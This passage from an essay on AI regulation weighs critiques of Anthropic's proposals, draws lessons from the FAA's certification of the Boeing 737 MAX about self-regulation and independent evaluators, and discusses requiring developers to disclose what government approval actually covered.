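The proposals have critics on several sides. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance, and a company that already tests extensively would find such rules easier to meet than a small rival would. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects that the plan is too weak. He and his co-authors at the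 AI Futures Project want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and seek an international agreement, because they do not think anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. If they are right, better tests would mostly show that the models should not be released.

The FAA is a useful example because it certified the 737 MAX. According to the shareholders' complaint, the agency often let Boeing regulate itself and relied on an assessment that Boeing had not updated. Evaluators inside the company might have seen that the software had changed and heard from the engineer who asked in 2015 whether the plane was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Amodei's third principle addresses that weakness, provided the evaluators can report their findings without the company's permission. In March 2019 the FAA grounded the whole fleet, using a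 power that most AI regulators lack.

If a government could block a model's release, customers would have better reason to read its consent as approval. "Approved" would accurately describe the model's legal status, making it even easier to assume that officials had checked everything else. Congress could include a rule like 21 CFR 807.97 in the same law, requiring developers to state what the government had tested whenever they mentioned its consent.
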